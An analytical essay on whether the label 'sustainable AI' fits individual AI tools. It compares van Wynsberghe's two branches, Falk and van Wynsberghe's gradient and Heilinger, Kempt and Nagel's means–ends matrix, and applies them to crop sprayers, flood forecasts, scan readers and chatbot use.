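# Sustainable AI as a label: should AI tools both cut their own environmental impact and serve sustainability goals?

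## What does "sustainable AI" mean?

Sustainable AI, a term from the ethics of technology, covers making artificial intelligence less harmful to the environment, for example by training a language model on less electricity. It also covers using artificial intelligence to reach environmental or social goals, as when a farmer sprays less weedkiller because a camera and a trained model pick out the weeds. The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe joined the two under one name in 2021, and many later writers start from her version. She meant a field of research and a movement. Others apply the term to individual products, which raises the practical question of whether a given chatbot or farming tool deserves the name.

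### Sustainable development, its pillars and its goals

Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, trace the word "sustainable" to German forestry and a 1713 treatise by Hans Carl von Carlowitz on sustainable yields, which means felling trees no faster than they regrow. Its present meaning comes from the United Nations' 1987 report *Our Common Future*, usually called the Brundtland report after Gro Harlem Brundtland, who chaired the commission that wrote it. The commission called development sustainable if it satisfies people's needs today "without compromising the ability of future generations" to provide for themselves. This definition involves two ideas. The first is need, above all the essential needs of the world's poor, to which the commission gave "overriding priority". The second is that the present state of technology and social organisation limits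 how much the environment can supply, now and later.

This allows economies to keep growing. The commissioners thought that developing countries needed growth of about 3 per cent a year per person to noticeably reduce absolute poverty, and that rich countries could keep growing if they shifted towards activities that use less material and energy. They also accepted felling forest in one part of a river basin and planting in another, provided the planners had allowed for the effects on soil, water and species. They were judging the path of whole societies over generations, so a single wood, factory or machine could hardly be sustainable or unsustainable in their sense on its own. This matters for "sustainable AI" because people now attach the phrase to pieces of software.

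People often divide sustainability into three "pillars": environment, society and economy. The idea has no single author. A 1980 conservation strategy called for planners to weigh social and ecological factors along with economic ones, and the economist Edward Barbier seems to have drawn the first version of the three overlapping circles in 1987. In 2015, governments built the pillars into the United Nations agenda *Transforming our world*, which contains the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The 17 goals have 169 targets, most of them for 2030. The goals include ending poverty and hunger, clean energy, economic growth and action on climate change. The signatories described them as "integrated and indivisible" and as balancing the three dimensions of sustainability.

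The three pillars can conflict. A data centre may bring income to a dry region while drawing on its scarce water. *Sustainable AI means looking beyond data centers*, from the online magazine RESET, reports protests against new data centres in regions that already suffer from drought. A planning authority that knows only that it should balance the three pillars still has no way to decide which to compromise on.

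Kondratenko, Kondratenko and Kamberov (2025) argue in *May AI be sustainable?* that the pillars are equally important, using the Swedish galleon Vasa as an example. Built in 1627, the Vasa was a wooden, zero-emission ship with the biggest and best sails its designers could give it. It sank about 1,300 metres into its maiden voyage, killing 30 to 50 people. The example shows that a technology with an excellent environmental record can fail on safety and cost, but this supports only a minimum standard on each pillar. It leaves open whether the pillars are equally important in the hard cases, where a technology already meets those minimums.

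Other people do rank them. One common picture puts the economy inside society and society inside nature, on the grounds that no economy outlasts the ecosystems it depends on. The United Nations commission put the essential needs of the poor first, and said development must at the very least leave intact the atmosphere, waters, soils and living beings that support life. People disagree most sharply about economic growth. The commission saw it as a major way to reduce poverty, and so the environmental damage that poverty causes, whereas its critics see endless growth on a finite planet as the underlying problem.

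Owe and Baum think the pillars are a weak foundation. They point out that the categories overlap, since trade is a social activity and everything people do is environmental because people are part of nature. The pillars also fit poorly with the ordinary meaning of "sustainable", which is able to last. Some air and water pollution disperses quickly and barely affects later generations, while education and investment may affect them a great deal.

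### Van Wynsberghe's two branches

Van Wynsberghe brought this concept of sustainability into AI ethics, with its ranking still unsettled. She described two earlier waves of AI ethics, the first about superintelligence and robot uprisings and the second about biased data, opaque algorithms and facial recognition. She called for a third wave that would confront the environmental impact of AI. It would cover both the technology itself (the hardware, training methods and data processing) and the ways it is applied, and she divided it into two branches.

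AI for sustainability means using AI to reach a sustainability goal, such as SDG 7, affordable and clean energy. It already had organisations and public attention behind it. Sustainability of AI means measuring and reducing AI's own environmental impact. It covers the computing power a training run takes, the source of the electricity and the carbon dioxide that results. She found too little research and funding in this second area.

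Her central claim is that nobody can achieve AI for sustainability without also addressing the sustainability of AI. This could be advice to the field, meaning that researchers as a group should study both. It could also be a condition on each application, meaning that nobody may count an energy-saving model as a contribution to sustainability without examining what the model itself consumes. Most of her paper fits the first, milder reading. But she also wrote that people can no longer talk about AI for the climate without considering the impact of developing the particular model in question, and that remark could be the basis for a test of individual tools.

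Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because a model that saves far more energy than it uses does some good even if nobody has measured its consumption. It holds up better as a claim about knowledge, since nobody can tell whether the model helps on balance without measuring both what it saves and what it uses. "Addressing" is also vague. A developer could address a model's footprint (the resources it uses and the pollution it causes over its life) by measuring it, shrinking it, or arguing that the task justifies it. Van Wynsberghe proposed that public bodies assess whether a model's task is proportionate to its environmental impact.

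She wanted the field to cover the whole life cycle of AI, which she listed as design, training, development, validation, re-tuning, implementation and use. Her list omits mining, chip manufacture and disposal, although she counted hardware as part of the subject. In *Artificial Intelligence, Power and Sustainability*, Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe later drew attention to the miners who extract the metals for AI hardware and the people who live beside heaps of discarded electronics. Neither group has a voice in debates about AI. *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Weizenbaum Institute's journal, also presents the subject as a field of research concerned with the entire life cycle, including data gathering.

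Van Wynsberghe described three tensions within the field:

- between innovation in AI and a fair distribution of resources, since electricity that trains a model could have heated somebody's home;
- between justice towards future generations and justice among people alive now;
- between the needs of the environment, society and the economy.

She did not try to resolve them. She wrote that her paper was meant to inspire readers to remember that AI has environmental costs, and she left others to work through the pillars.

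Her closing definition fits that purpose. She called sustainable AI "a movement to foster change" at every stage in the life of AI products, from the first idea to governance, towards "greater ecological integrity and social justice". Because it describes a movement, the definition sets no standard for certifying an individual AI tool as sustainable. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe say explicitly that the idea was to make people look beyond individual applications to the physical infrastructure of AI, and to the exploitation of people and the planet that comes with it. They also ask what society wants to sustain. If the answer is the present way of making AI, sustaining it would preserve the injustices they describe.

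### How a movement became a label for tools

The adjective was already used for individual systems before van Wynsberghe published her definition. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that required AI systems to be "sustainable and environmentally friendly", which treated sustainability as a property of individual systems. Hasselbalch and van Wynsberghe both belonged to the group.

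In *Challenging AI for Sustainability*, Falk and van Wynsberghe (2023) searched two research databases for publications on AI and sustainability and found 8,756, or roughly 6,700 after removing duplicates and certain formats. The yearly number did not pass 200 until 2017 and came close to 2,000 in 2022. The search terms included words as general as "energy" and "policy", so the figures probably overstate interest in the concept itself. They had planned to sort the publications into van Wynsberghe's two branches but gave up because researchers shared no common understanding of what belonged under AI for sustainability.

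One paper in their results shows how loosely the label is applied. Atmaja and Fukushi had reviewed machine-learning methods for predicting coastal floods and had never presented their work as AI for sustainability. Data scientists at the publisher Elsevier had built keyword searches, with some help from machine learning, to match papers to the SDGs. These searches assigned the flood paper to four goals, including climate action and life below water, based on its topic alone.

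Falk and van Wynsberghe responded by classifying the AI system that a paper discusses, rather than the research itself, and by setting stricter conditions for calling it AI for sustainability. Van Wynsberghe thus helped to apply vocabulary she had used for the field to individual tools, partly to stop what the two call free riders, companies that use the term only to improve a product's image. Kondratenko and colleagues' more recent definition resembles a product test, since it counts AI as sustainable if it actively contributes to some sustainability goals without harming others.

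Some uses of "sustainable AI" have little to do with the environment. Owe and Baum cite the AI Sustainability Center, which used the term for an approach that treats AI's effects on people and society as no less important than commercial gain. They also found publications in which "sustainable" meant only that an AI system could keep working over time. A vendor could honestly use the phrase in either sense and still mislead a buyer who was thinking of carbon emissions.

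### Three orders of effect

Whether the phrase fits a single tool depends on which of the tool's effects count. A common scheme sorts them into three orders: effects of the system itself, effects of its use, and wider changes in behaviour and the economy. A navigation app, for example, has all three.

The app's first-order effects come from the electricity used by the phone and the servers that calculate routes, and from making and disposing of these devices. Specialists call the greenhouse gases from making, transporting and discarding hardware its embodied emissions, to distinguish them from the emissions from powering it. Both kinds of emissions, together with water use, mining damage and waste, make up the app's footprint.

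The second-order effect, also called the application effect, comes from how the app changes the driver's route. The car burns less fuel if the app steers the driver around a traffic jam, and more if it recommends a longer, faster motorway route. The size of the effect depends on a baseline, an estimate of what the driver would have done without the app, so the app saves no fuel for a commuter who would have taken the same short cut anyway.

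Third-order effects appear when people adapt. Suppose a trip that used to take 5 litres of fuel now takes 4.5. A driver who made nine trips a month used 45 litres. If the same driver now makes ten trips because driving is cheaper and less tiresome, the total is still 45 litres and no fuel is saved. Economists call such extra consumption a rebound effect. Over the years, commuters may also accept homes farther from work, and delivery firms may build new services that rely on easy routing.

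Of the two branches, sustainability of AI covers first-order effects, and AI for sustainability covers helpful second-order effects. Neither clearly covers third-order effects or harmful uses, such as a model that helps an oil company find more oil. Yet according to RESET, AI applications can cause more emissions or fewer, depending on how people design and use them.

Many writers speak of "direct" and "indirect" effects instead, but they define "indirect" differently. Falk and van Wynsberghe count the manufacture of hardware as an indirect effect of AI because it happens outside training and use. Others use "indirect" only for what an application changes in the world. Two estimates of AI's indirect emissions may therefore measure entirely different things.

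### "Green AI" and "AI for good"

"Green AI" is often used to mean sustainable AI, but it covers less. The term began in computer science, for research that tries to reduce the computing power it uses and reports that figure alongside accuracy. "Red AI" was the opposite, research that uses ever more computing power to improve accuracy. In this sense, green AI is part of the sustainability of AI, mainly the part that programmers can influence. It has little to do with mines or working conditions, and it applies regardless of what a model is for, so a very efficient model for finding oil would qualify. Some writers use the term more loosely for any application with an environmental benefit, such as counting trees from drone images, so readers have to check which sense a company intends.

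"AI for good", or "AI for social good", describes a system's purpose. Hasselbalch and Van Wynsberghe give it as an example of AI for sustainability, but the term covers much more than the environment. Falk and van Wynsberghe complain that almost any application in healthcare or agriculture can pass as AI for good, whether or not anyone has evaluated its broader effects. They quote the scholar Ben Green: "when the movement encompasses everything, it stands for nothing". A diagnostic model that saves lives but runs on coal-fired electricity may well be AI for good, but calling it sustainable would require further evidence, starting with its footprint.

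### What should last, and for how long?

Owe and Baum observe that sustainability in itself only describes whether something can continue. A sprinter's pace, for example, is unsustainable but not wrong. Sustainability becomes an ethical demand only when someone specifies what should be able to last, why, for how long, and how much effort the aim deserves.

Few AI researchers had spelled out what they meant by sustainability when Owe and Baum looked in September 2021. They collected 82 relevant publications from the first pages of two Google Scholar searches. Of these, 56 treated only humans as valuable for their own sake, 10 also included other species, ecosystems or the planet, and 16 were too vague to classify. In total, 74 gave no time scale, and none specified how much effort sustainability should receive. The sample is small, and Owe and Baum often had to infer a position from ambiguous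 wording, though the missing time scales are harder to attribute to interpretation.

The answers change what sustainable AI would involve. A developer who values nature only for its usefulness to people could in principle accept the loss of a species that nobody depends on, but that loss would count against the tool if species matter for their own sake. The time scale matters too. Owe and Baum argue for valuing nonhuman life and for treating all future times equally, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years. Over that period, the survival of civilisation becomes the main concern, so pandemics and runaway AI belong on the agenda alongside global warming. Even readers who find this horizon excessive can accept that a claim of sustainability is incomplete if it doesn't specify what is to be sustained and for how long.

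Owe and Baum also argue that the Brundtland definition sets a minimum, which a society living forever at bare subsistence would meet. Much AI development aims higher, at comfort and convenience. People do not strictly need AI to steer their cars or search the internet, and Owe and Baum conclude that such work generally falls outside the scope of sustainability. On their view, the purpose of a search engine counts neither for nor against sustainability, and its electricity use is a separate question.

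## What would a tool have to do to earn the label?

Van Wynsberghe's definition describes a movement, so deciding whether a particular tool, such as a crop sprayer or a chatbot, deserves the label requires separate conditions. Two groups of researchers proposed such conditions in 2023. Both started from van Wynsberghe's two branches and used a version of the two-part test, under which a tool deserves the label only if it limits its own harm and also serves a sustainability goal. They disagree about what counts as serving a goal, and about whether effects on people matter as well as effects on the environment.

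### Falk and van Wynsberghe's gradient

After Falk and van Wynsberghe gave up sorting their publications into the two branches, they compared the AI systems within each industry and kept finding the same two kinds. Some systems monitor or predict, such as those that forecast wind speeds or a building's electricity use. Others take action, such as routing power through a grid, scheduling traffic or spraying a field.

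Vinuesa and colleagues concluded in 2020 that AI could help to achieve 134 of the 169 SDG targets, including 93 per cent of the environmental ones. Falk and van Wynsberghe think this was too generous, because the study counted almost any software that could make a prediction or find a pattern in data. A category that wide would probably include something relevant to most targets.

Under their stricter definition, a system is "AI for sustainability" if it meets three conditions:

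- it provides information, for example by monitoring or forecasting;
- somebody has analysed the sustainability of the system itself;
- it has an action component that contributes to a sustainability goal.

The goal has to be environmental. Falk and van Wynsberghe want the system to reduce at least one of seven problems: climate change, acidification, ozone depletion, eutrophication (excess nutrients in water, which feed algae), chemical pollution, freshwater use and biodiversity loss. Health, poverty and education are not on the list, although the SDGs cover them.

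Systems that fall short of the top label, "AI for sustainability", get one of two lesser labels. The higher of these is "AI towards sustainability", for systems that supply useful information without acting on it. The lower only names the industry, as in "AI in agriculture".

They apply it to four examples. The first is a model that forecasts how much electricity individual households will use, which is hard because people's habits vary by hour, day and season. They place it on the middle step. Good forecasts help with planning, but a government that expects demand to rise can build wind farms or import more fossil fuel, and the model doesn't influence that choice. The second is a system that controls the flow of power in a community microgrid, a small local electricity network. Wind and solar power fluctuate quickly and disturb the voltage. The system corrects for this in real time, which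 reduces losses and lets the network use more renewable power. It meets the action condition because it makes these corrections itself.

Their third example, a neural network that picks out extreme weather in large climate simulations, belongs to the middle step. It may improve scientists' understanding of the climate, but its findings don't directly lead to action.

The crop sprayer is their best case. The product, xarvio, belongs to the agricultural division of the chemical company BASF (BASF Digital Farming, 2020). It combines data on weather, light, season and the position of weeds, and calculates within milliseconds how much to spray. In European field trials on cereals, farmers used 30 per cent less fungicide and had 72 per cent less left over in their tanks. In Brazil, a version with cameras that recognise weeds cut weed spraying by 61 per cent on average, saving herbicide and water.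 These savings are large, but each percentage depends on how the farmers would otherwise have sprayed.

Neither the sprayer nor the microgrid controller has earned the full title. Falk and van Wynsberghe give no footprint for either, so the second condition is still open. They admit that developers rarely carry out such an analysis, and therefore "generally refuse" for now to call any system AI for sustainability, although earlier in the paper they said that applications with an action component could have the label. The household forecaster reaches the middle step without a footprint analysis, but Falk and van Wynsberghe later make that analysis a further necessary condition. If it applies to the middle step too, the forecaster drops back to "AI in energy".

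### Two loose joints in the test

Falk and van Wynsberghe call information a necessary condition and action a sufficient one. If action were sufficient, a system that acted would need nothing else to earn the label, yet they also require the footprint analysis. Action doesn't guarantee an environmental benefit either. A sprayer can misclassify a crop as a weed, and a farmer can spend the money saved on herbicide on cultivating more land. It is simpler to treat information, action and the footprint analysis as each necessary and together sufficient for the label, although a tool could then hold the label and still do no good overall.

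The other weak point is the footprint condition, because developers can analyse a footprint without reducing it. Falk and van Wynsberghe say at one point that developers must take the environmental damage into account and also reduce it, for example by using less energy, but their final definition mentions only the analysis. As a first step, they propose that developers record the electricity used in training with a program such as CodeCarbon, convert it into emissions and publish the figure.

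Under the final wording, a company could pass by measuring and publishing an enormous footprint without changing anything, while a farmers' cooperative running a tiny model on an old laptop would fail if it never measured anything. Falk and van Wynsberghe hope that publication will push developers to write more efficient code or move their computing to places with renewable electricity, and it may do so. But a reader who sees the label would reasonably assume somebody had found the footprint acceptable, and no step of the test requires that. Falk and van Wynsberghe set no upper limit on the footprint. They could hardly have derived one from the benefits, since they also think nobody can yet calculate whether such systems do more good than harm overall.

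### Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel's matrix

The other proposal also covers social sustainability. Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel (2023), in *Beware of sustainable AI!*, keep van Wynsberghe's distinction but describe it as one between means and ends. The means are the AI system and everything needed to build, run and discard it. The ends are what people use it to achieve. The paper divides both means and ends into an environmental and a social dimension, which gives four categories.

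| | Environmental | Social |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Energy and materials consumed, toxic waste | Pay and safety of workers, including miners; where the training data came from |
| **Ends** | For example, better estimates of biodiversity in remote areas | For example, organising farm resources to avoid famine |

They deliberately leave out the economic pillar. In their view, economic growth matters only as a way to give people good lives in a healthy environment, and perpetual growth may undermine both.

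A tool that does well in one or several boxes has "thin" sustainability. It has "thick" sustainability only if it does well in every box that applies to it, and Heilinger and colleagues would use the word "sustainable" on its own only for that case. In one of their examples, an AI application looks for ways to protect biodiversity and recommends that people abandon settlements where they have lived for a long time. The plan would fail in the social box no matter how many species it saved. The application would still qualify on Falk and van Wynsberghe's gradient, provided that someone carried out the plan and analysed the software's footprint, because their list includes biodiversity but not the people displaced.

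The thick standard also avoids the old dispute about which pillar comes first. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects, adopts a model that ranks the environment above social goals and social goals above economic ones. The matrix needs no such ranking, since a gain in one box can never make up for a failure in another. But if a hospital or a ministry has to choose between two products that each fail in a different box, the matrix offers no way to tell which is better.

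Heilinger and colleagues assess a large language model from Google against the label and find that it fails overall. They draw on a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that compared such models to parrots. The model does badly on environmental means because training it took a lot of energy. On environmental ends it is "at best, neutral", because nobody had explained how it would help the environment. The social ends are disputed. The developers had filtered sexual and racial language out of the training data to prevent abusive output, but critics replied that the filter also removed the language of some subcultures and made them less visible. On social means, Heilinger and colleagues question where the training data came from and point to the damage that the 2021 paper did to the careers of Gebru and others at Google.

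The exercise shows how much the matrix leaves to the assessor. The point about Gebru is evidence about an employer, so it would count equally against any other tool from the same company, even one that only forecast floods. The matrix also has no thresholds. Every AI system uses some electricity and mined metal, so none can have a positive effect on the environment as a means. "Positive" in that box has to mean something like "low enough", and Heilinger and colleagues don't say how low. Nor does the matrix include a measurement. Falk and van Wynsberghe ask for one but set no limit, and a usable test would need both.

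They also doubt that a tool with thick sustainability would be truly sustainable in an economy built on permanent growth. Each system might be efficient and fairly made, but total consumption still rises if companies keep building more of them. This concern is serious, but it makes the verdict depend on things no developer controls. *Rethinking Sustainable AI* goes further and treats the enthusiasm for sustainable AI as a distraction that takes over genuine climate solutions and creates an illusion of progress, a view that leaves no reason to apply either test.

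### Does a partial improvement deserve credit?

Heilinger and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own standard. Suppose a company halves the electricity its model uses and changes nothing else. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that something gets better and nothing gets worse. It seems perverse to tell the company that its product is no more sustainable than before, and it might be wiser to welcome the improvement and let the company call its product sustainable.

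They reply that sustainability is a powerful idea and should stay an ambitious goal. If every small gain earned the label, companies could use it to win public approval while the rest of their practice stayed harmful. They argue that something that becomes less unsustainable in one respect may still be unsustainable overall, so calling it sustainable would be inaccurate.

As a matter of wording, it seems right not to call an AI tool "sustainable" just because it has reduced its environmental impact. A doctor can be pleased that a patient has gone from forty cigarettes a day to twenty without calling him a non-smoker. A buyer who reads "sustainable" on a website will think it describes the whole product, not just an improvement to the cooling system.

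The reply is weaker on incentives. Heilinger and colleagues would keep the strict standard even if no existing AI technology met it, and they hope it will encourage greater efforts, but they offer no evidence that it would. The label gives a company no reason to move closer to a standard it has no prospect of meeting. The term "thin sustainability" is meant to acknowledge partial success, but companies could easily drop the word "thin" in their marketing.

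The company in the example could say that its model uses half as much electricity per task as last year's version. That claim credits the company for exactly what it did, and customers can check it. The objection holds only if "sustainable" is the only praise available. It does show, though, that a strict label needs plainer claims alongside it, or customers won't be able to tell which firms have improved.

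### Three tools under both tests

The two tests give different results for ordinary tools. The table applies them to the crop sprayer, a model that forecasts river floods, and a program that marks suspicious spots on hospital scans for a radiologist to check. "Open" means the answer depends on facts about the particular product, such as its electricity use or the working conditions of the people who labelled its training data.

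| | Crop sprayer | Flood forecaster | Hospital scan reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | | | |
| Provides information? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Own footprint analysed? | Open | Open | Open |
| Acts for an environmental goal? | Yes, less pesticide | No | No |
| Title | AI for sustainability, once someone analyses the footprint | AI towards sustainability | AI in health care |
| **Matrix** | | | |
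| Environmental means | Open | Open | Open |
| Social means | Open | Open | Open |
| Environmental ends | Positive | Roughly neutral | Roughly neutral |
| Social ends | Probably positive, less contact with pesticides | Positive if warnings reach people | Positive if diagnoses improve |
| Verdict | Thin, and thick if the means pass | Thin, and thick only if the means pass and the neutral box doesn't count | Thin, and thick only if the means pass and the neutral box doesn't count |

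The sprayer does well on both tests, since its purpose is environmental and it acts by itself. It can't earn either label yet because information is missing about its cameras, computers and training runs, and about the people who supplied the data.

Falk and van Wynsberghe place flood forecasts below the top of the gradient because a forecast is not an action. They do not discuss another problem, which would remain even if the system acted. Suppose an engineer connected the model to a floodgate that closed whenever the model predicted high water. In the best case, the system would save lives, but it would still have trouble meeting the third condition, because saving people from drowning improves none of the seven environmental indicators. A defender could count the gate as a measure against pollution, since floods wash heating oil and sewage into rivers, but that would be a strange reason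 to give it a better label.

On the matrix, saving lives counts directly, so the flood forecaster and the scan reader score the same. This is the better result if sustainability includes people's basic needs, as the United Nations commission thought. But it should worry anyone who reads "sustainable AI" as a claim about the environment, because a tool could score well on ends without helping the environment at all.

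### Does a forecast count for less than an action?

Falk and van Wynsberghe defend the demand for action by pointing to the July 2021 floods in western Germany. Officials knew that certain areas were very likely to flood, but they did not widely warn the people living there. In the two worst-affected states, Rhineland-Palatinate and North Rhine-Westphalia, 184 people died. Falk and van Wynsberghe conclude that information does not necessarily change what happens, and that failure to act is the main obstacle to dealing with climate change.

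The figures they quote come from *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of 1,315 residents of the two states a few weeks after the flood. Thirty-five per cent of respondents in North Rhine-Westphalia and 29 per cent in Rhineland-Palatinate had received no warning. Of those who were warned, 85 per cent did not expect very severe flooding and 46 per cent did not know well enough how to protect themselves. The researchers recruited mainly through Facebook and local newspapers and reached few people over 80. Since old people were overrepresented among the dead, the survey may understate how badly the warnings failed those most at risk.

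These results support part of the argument, since a more accurate forecast on an official's screen would not have helped a resident whom nobody warned. But the same survey contains evidence against it. Most respondents took emergency measures when the water came, and the share who did nothing was about as small as in earlier floods. They rated these measures as not very effective, mostly because the water was so high and its extent had surprised them. Those who knew what to do reported better results. Many people acted but lacked timely information that they could use.

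Thieken and colleagues treat forecasting, warning and response as one system, which succeeds only if all its parts work together. After a severe flood in 2002, Germany's weather service added a new top warning level and some states centralised their forecasting. Warnings worked better in the river flood of 2013. They also cite an estimate that weather information and warnings save hundreds of lives and prevent €460 million to €2.7 billion in losses each year in Europe. If that is even roughly right, a forecast that people act on can be very valuable. Ranking it below a machine that acts alone would be arbitrary, because sirens and evacuations also depend on a forecast.

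The gradient can rank tools in the wrong order. The benefit of a forecast is roughly the chance that somebody acts on it, multiplied by the good that the action does. Automation makes action almost certain, which is useful, but it doesn't change how much each action achieves. Suppose a model reports 100 leaks in a gas network, repair crews fix 30 of them, and each repair keeps 10 tonnes of methane out of the air. The reports have prevented 300 tonnes of emissions. Another system adjusts pipe pressure automatically and prevents 50 tonnes. The gradient ranks the automatic system higher, although the reports did six times as much good.

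Even automatic systems depend on people. A farmer has to buy the sprayer, fill it and leave it switched on. Falk and van Wynsberghe partly concede this in a footnote, which says that a human, an artificial agent or both can carry out the action. On that reading, a flood forecast could meet the action condition if it were part of a working warning service. Yet in their examples they treat forecasts as falling short no matter how good they are, and in their conclusion they ask for a direct connection between the AI system and the action.

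Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, gives a better argument for something like their demand. He thinks people already know enough to act in most areas of climate and biodiversity protection. Using AI to gather more data on forest health or biodiversity therefore produces what he calls "unformation", findings that lead to no action because people already knew enough. He adds that decision-makers may use the wait for better data as an excuse for delay. He thinks more information is never bad in itself, but that the harm AI does to people and the environment may be too great to justify gathering it out of curiosity.

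This changes the question from whether the tool acts to whether the information was missing. A tenth survey showing that a forest is dying would fail if the ministry that commissioned it had ignored the first nine. A forecast of tonight's river level would normally pass, because nobody could have known that level last week. Rehak's criterion also explains the German case better than the gradient does. Where officials already knew that a flood was likely and the warning didn't get through, a more precise prediction would have added little, and the money would have been better spent on sirens and clear instructions. But his claim that people already know enough in most cases is very broad, and he supports it more by argument than by surveying the cases. It seems stronger for deciding whether to cut emissions than for finding which pipe is leaking.

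To meet a workable version of the action condition, the developer of a forecasting tool would therefore have to show who receives the output, what decision it informs and how often that decision has followed. Thieken and colleagues describe a plan of this kind for floods, with fixed thresholds and rules on when, how and whom to warn. A flood model that feeds into such a plan has a better claim to the label than one that only appears in a journal. The same evidence would help to judge an automatic system, which may act constantly but achieve little.

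### Tools with no environmental purpose

Most AI tools, including chatbots and translation programs, have no environmental purpose. On Falk and van Wynsberghe's gradient, such a tool can only be "AI in" some industry, which is the lowest step, even if its developers run it on very little electricity, publish every figure and buy only carefully sourced hardware. This makes sense for a scale of AI for sustainability alone, which is how Falk and van Wynsberghe present the gradient. They say separately that there should be accountability for the environmental damage caused by all AI applications. The gradient makes less sense as a scale for the whole label "sustainable AI", because limiting harm would not move a tool up the scale.

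The gradient also has no step for tools that make things worse. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) gives fossil fuel extraction and targeted advertising as examples of harmful uses that the two branches leave out. A model that helps an oil company find new fields would count as "AI in oil extraction", on the same step as the hospital scan reader. A buyer who saw only the titles could not tell that one of them leads to more oil being burned.

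The matrix rules out thick sustainability for the oil model, because its effect on environmental ends is negative and one failure is enough. The result for the scan reader depends on the phrase "if applicable". If the box for environmental ends does not apply to a medical tool, the scan reader can reach thick sustainability through its medical benefits and decent means. If the box applies to every tool, a neutral score may not be enough, in which case a hospital program would have to help the environment to count as sustainable. Heilinger and colleagues do not settle this. They gave the language model a neutral score for environmental ends instead of leaving the box out, but the model failed in other boxes, so the case doesn't show whether a neutral score is enough.

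The choice matters because a company could misuse the exemption. The maker of an advertising system might correctly say that its product has no environmental purpose and conclude that the environmental box doesn't apply. But Heilinger and colleagues want to assess outcomes as well as aims, and an advertising system that works gets people to buy more goods, which must be made and shipped. The exemption is safe only if it depends on a tool's effects. The advertising system would then not qualify, but the makers of a scan reader could leave the box empty after checking that using it changes little outside the hospital.

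## Should every AI tool try to earn it?

Suppose the makers of the hospital scan reader find that using it changes little outside the hospital. They keep the model small, run it on renewable electricity and pay decent wages to the people who label the scans. Under the two-part test, they still couldn't use the label unless the program also served a sustainability goal, and it is not obvious that they should try to make it do so.

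Anyone can reasonably ask every developer to limit harm. It is much harder to justify asking every developer to advance a sustainability goal, for the following reasons:

1. Every AI tool uses electricity and hardware, so every tool does some environmental harm.
2. Whoever causes harm should limit it as far as the purpose allows, whatever the purpose is.
3. A tool can be worth having for reasons that have nothing to do with the environment, such as finding tumours.
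4. People who owe some effort towards sustainability goals may make it wherever it achieves most. They do not owe it through every product.
5. The label requires a tool to limit its harm and also to advance a goal.

The first two premises mean that every developer has a duty to limit harm. The next two mean that a developer may leave sustainability goals to other tools and other people. Given the fifth, the developers of many good tools have no reason to seek the label.

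This argument is an inference from several authors' work, and none of them makes it in full. Policy Circle's commentary *AI and sustainability* comes closest, calling it "foolish to label every AI application sustainable", but it objects to labels without a measurable net gain and does not discuss whether a medical or educational tool should also serve an environmental purpose. The opposite view also has few open defenders. The World Economic Forum wants sustainability to be "a first-class requirement for every model, workload and purchase decision", but this is mainly a demand to limit harm, since the advantages it promises engineers are faster models, lower costs and products that scale well, which all come from efficiency.

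### Limiting harm

Falk and van Wynsberghe compare AI with other high-emission industries when they ask for accountability from all AI applications. The comparison is a good one, because a government that requires a cement works to filter its dust applies the rule whether the cement will go into a wind farm or a car park.

Kim, Rothschild and colleagues, in *What's Your Stake in Sustainability of AI?* (2024), give a similar reason for studying only the sustainability of AI, which is that it "plays into all systems", including those people use to promote sustainability. A crop sprayer that uses AI needs chips and electricity just as a chatbot does. They divide the people with a stake into industry, practitioners, regulators, advocacy groups and the general public, though one programmer may belong to several of these groups. They worked informally, reading and talking with colleagues for a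 year, and they list who has a role without measuring how much damage each group causes.

Developers have a duty to limit harm but can't eliminate it, so they have to judge how much consumption a tool's purpose justifies. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that a 1 per cent increase in accuracy raised energy costs by 30 to 50 per cent. That extra accuracy might help the scan reader catch tumours early, but hardly anyone would notice it in an app that recommends films. The same duty can therefore justify the extra electricity for the scan reader and rule it out for the film app.

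Some companies never make this judgement. In an interview study, *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), six participants reported that their companies were doing nothing to reduce the environmental impact of AI. One manager was convinced that their company spent much of its AI money without considering the footprint. Someone who led sustainable IT at another company said that its AI board had looked into the impact and thought it very small. A few interviews can't establish how common this is, but they do show that some companies are not already meeting the duty.

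A tool has no duties, so the duty to earn the label must fall on people. *The ethics in sustainable AI* (Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 academic papers on the environmental impact of AI and recorded who was named as responsible in each. Developers were named in 73 papers, policymakers in 17 and users in 6.

### Is one user's share too small to count?

When it comes to individual users, some well-informed people agree with the board that the impact is very small. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked Andy Masley, an independent AI researcher, whether personal chatbot use is a significant part of anyone's environmental footprint. He replied that he knew of basically no major researcher who had found that it is. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley guesses that one second of walking outdoors uses as much water as about seven prompts, because walking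 wears out shoes and factories need water to make new ones. He concludes that people can hardly raise their footprint by using a chatbot, since they would otherwise spend that time on something that uses more.

Hannah Ritchie, in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, checked Masley's assumptions and came to the same view. She also considered that the usual estimates of energy per query might be at least ten times too high, which would make the case even stronger. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes her conclusion that she has stopped worrying about individual use and thinks her readers should too.

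The usual answer is that small amounts add up. Kunkel and colleagues accept that the impact of a single prompt may be close to negligible, but they cite a forecast that AI data centres' energy use will more than quadruple between 2024 and 2030. They also think companies are unlikely to limit the number of prompts voluntarily.

Adding up the users does not by itself refute Masley, however, because if chatbots cause 1 per cent of each person's emissions, they also cause 1 per cent of everyone's combined emissions. The total still matters because it includes a great deal of computing that no member of the public prompted, such as training the next model. It is also growing fast and straining particular power grids and rivers. Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* quotes an expert named Roling, who thinks AI is not what breaks an individual's carbon budget, yet it puts "tremendous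 strain" on energy systems in the United States. Roling would have regulators set standards for the efficiency, water use and location of the largest data centres, and leave alone people who ask a chatbot for a recipe.

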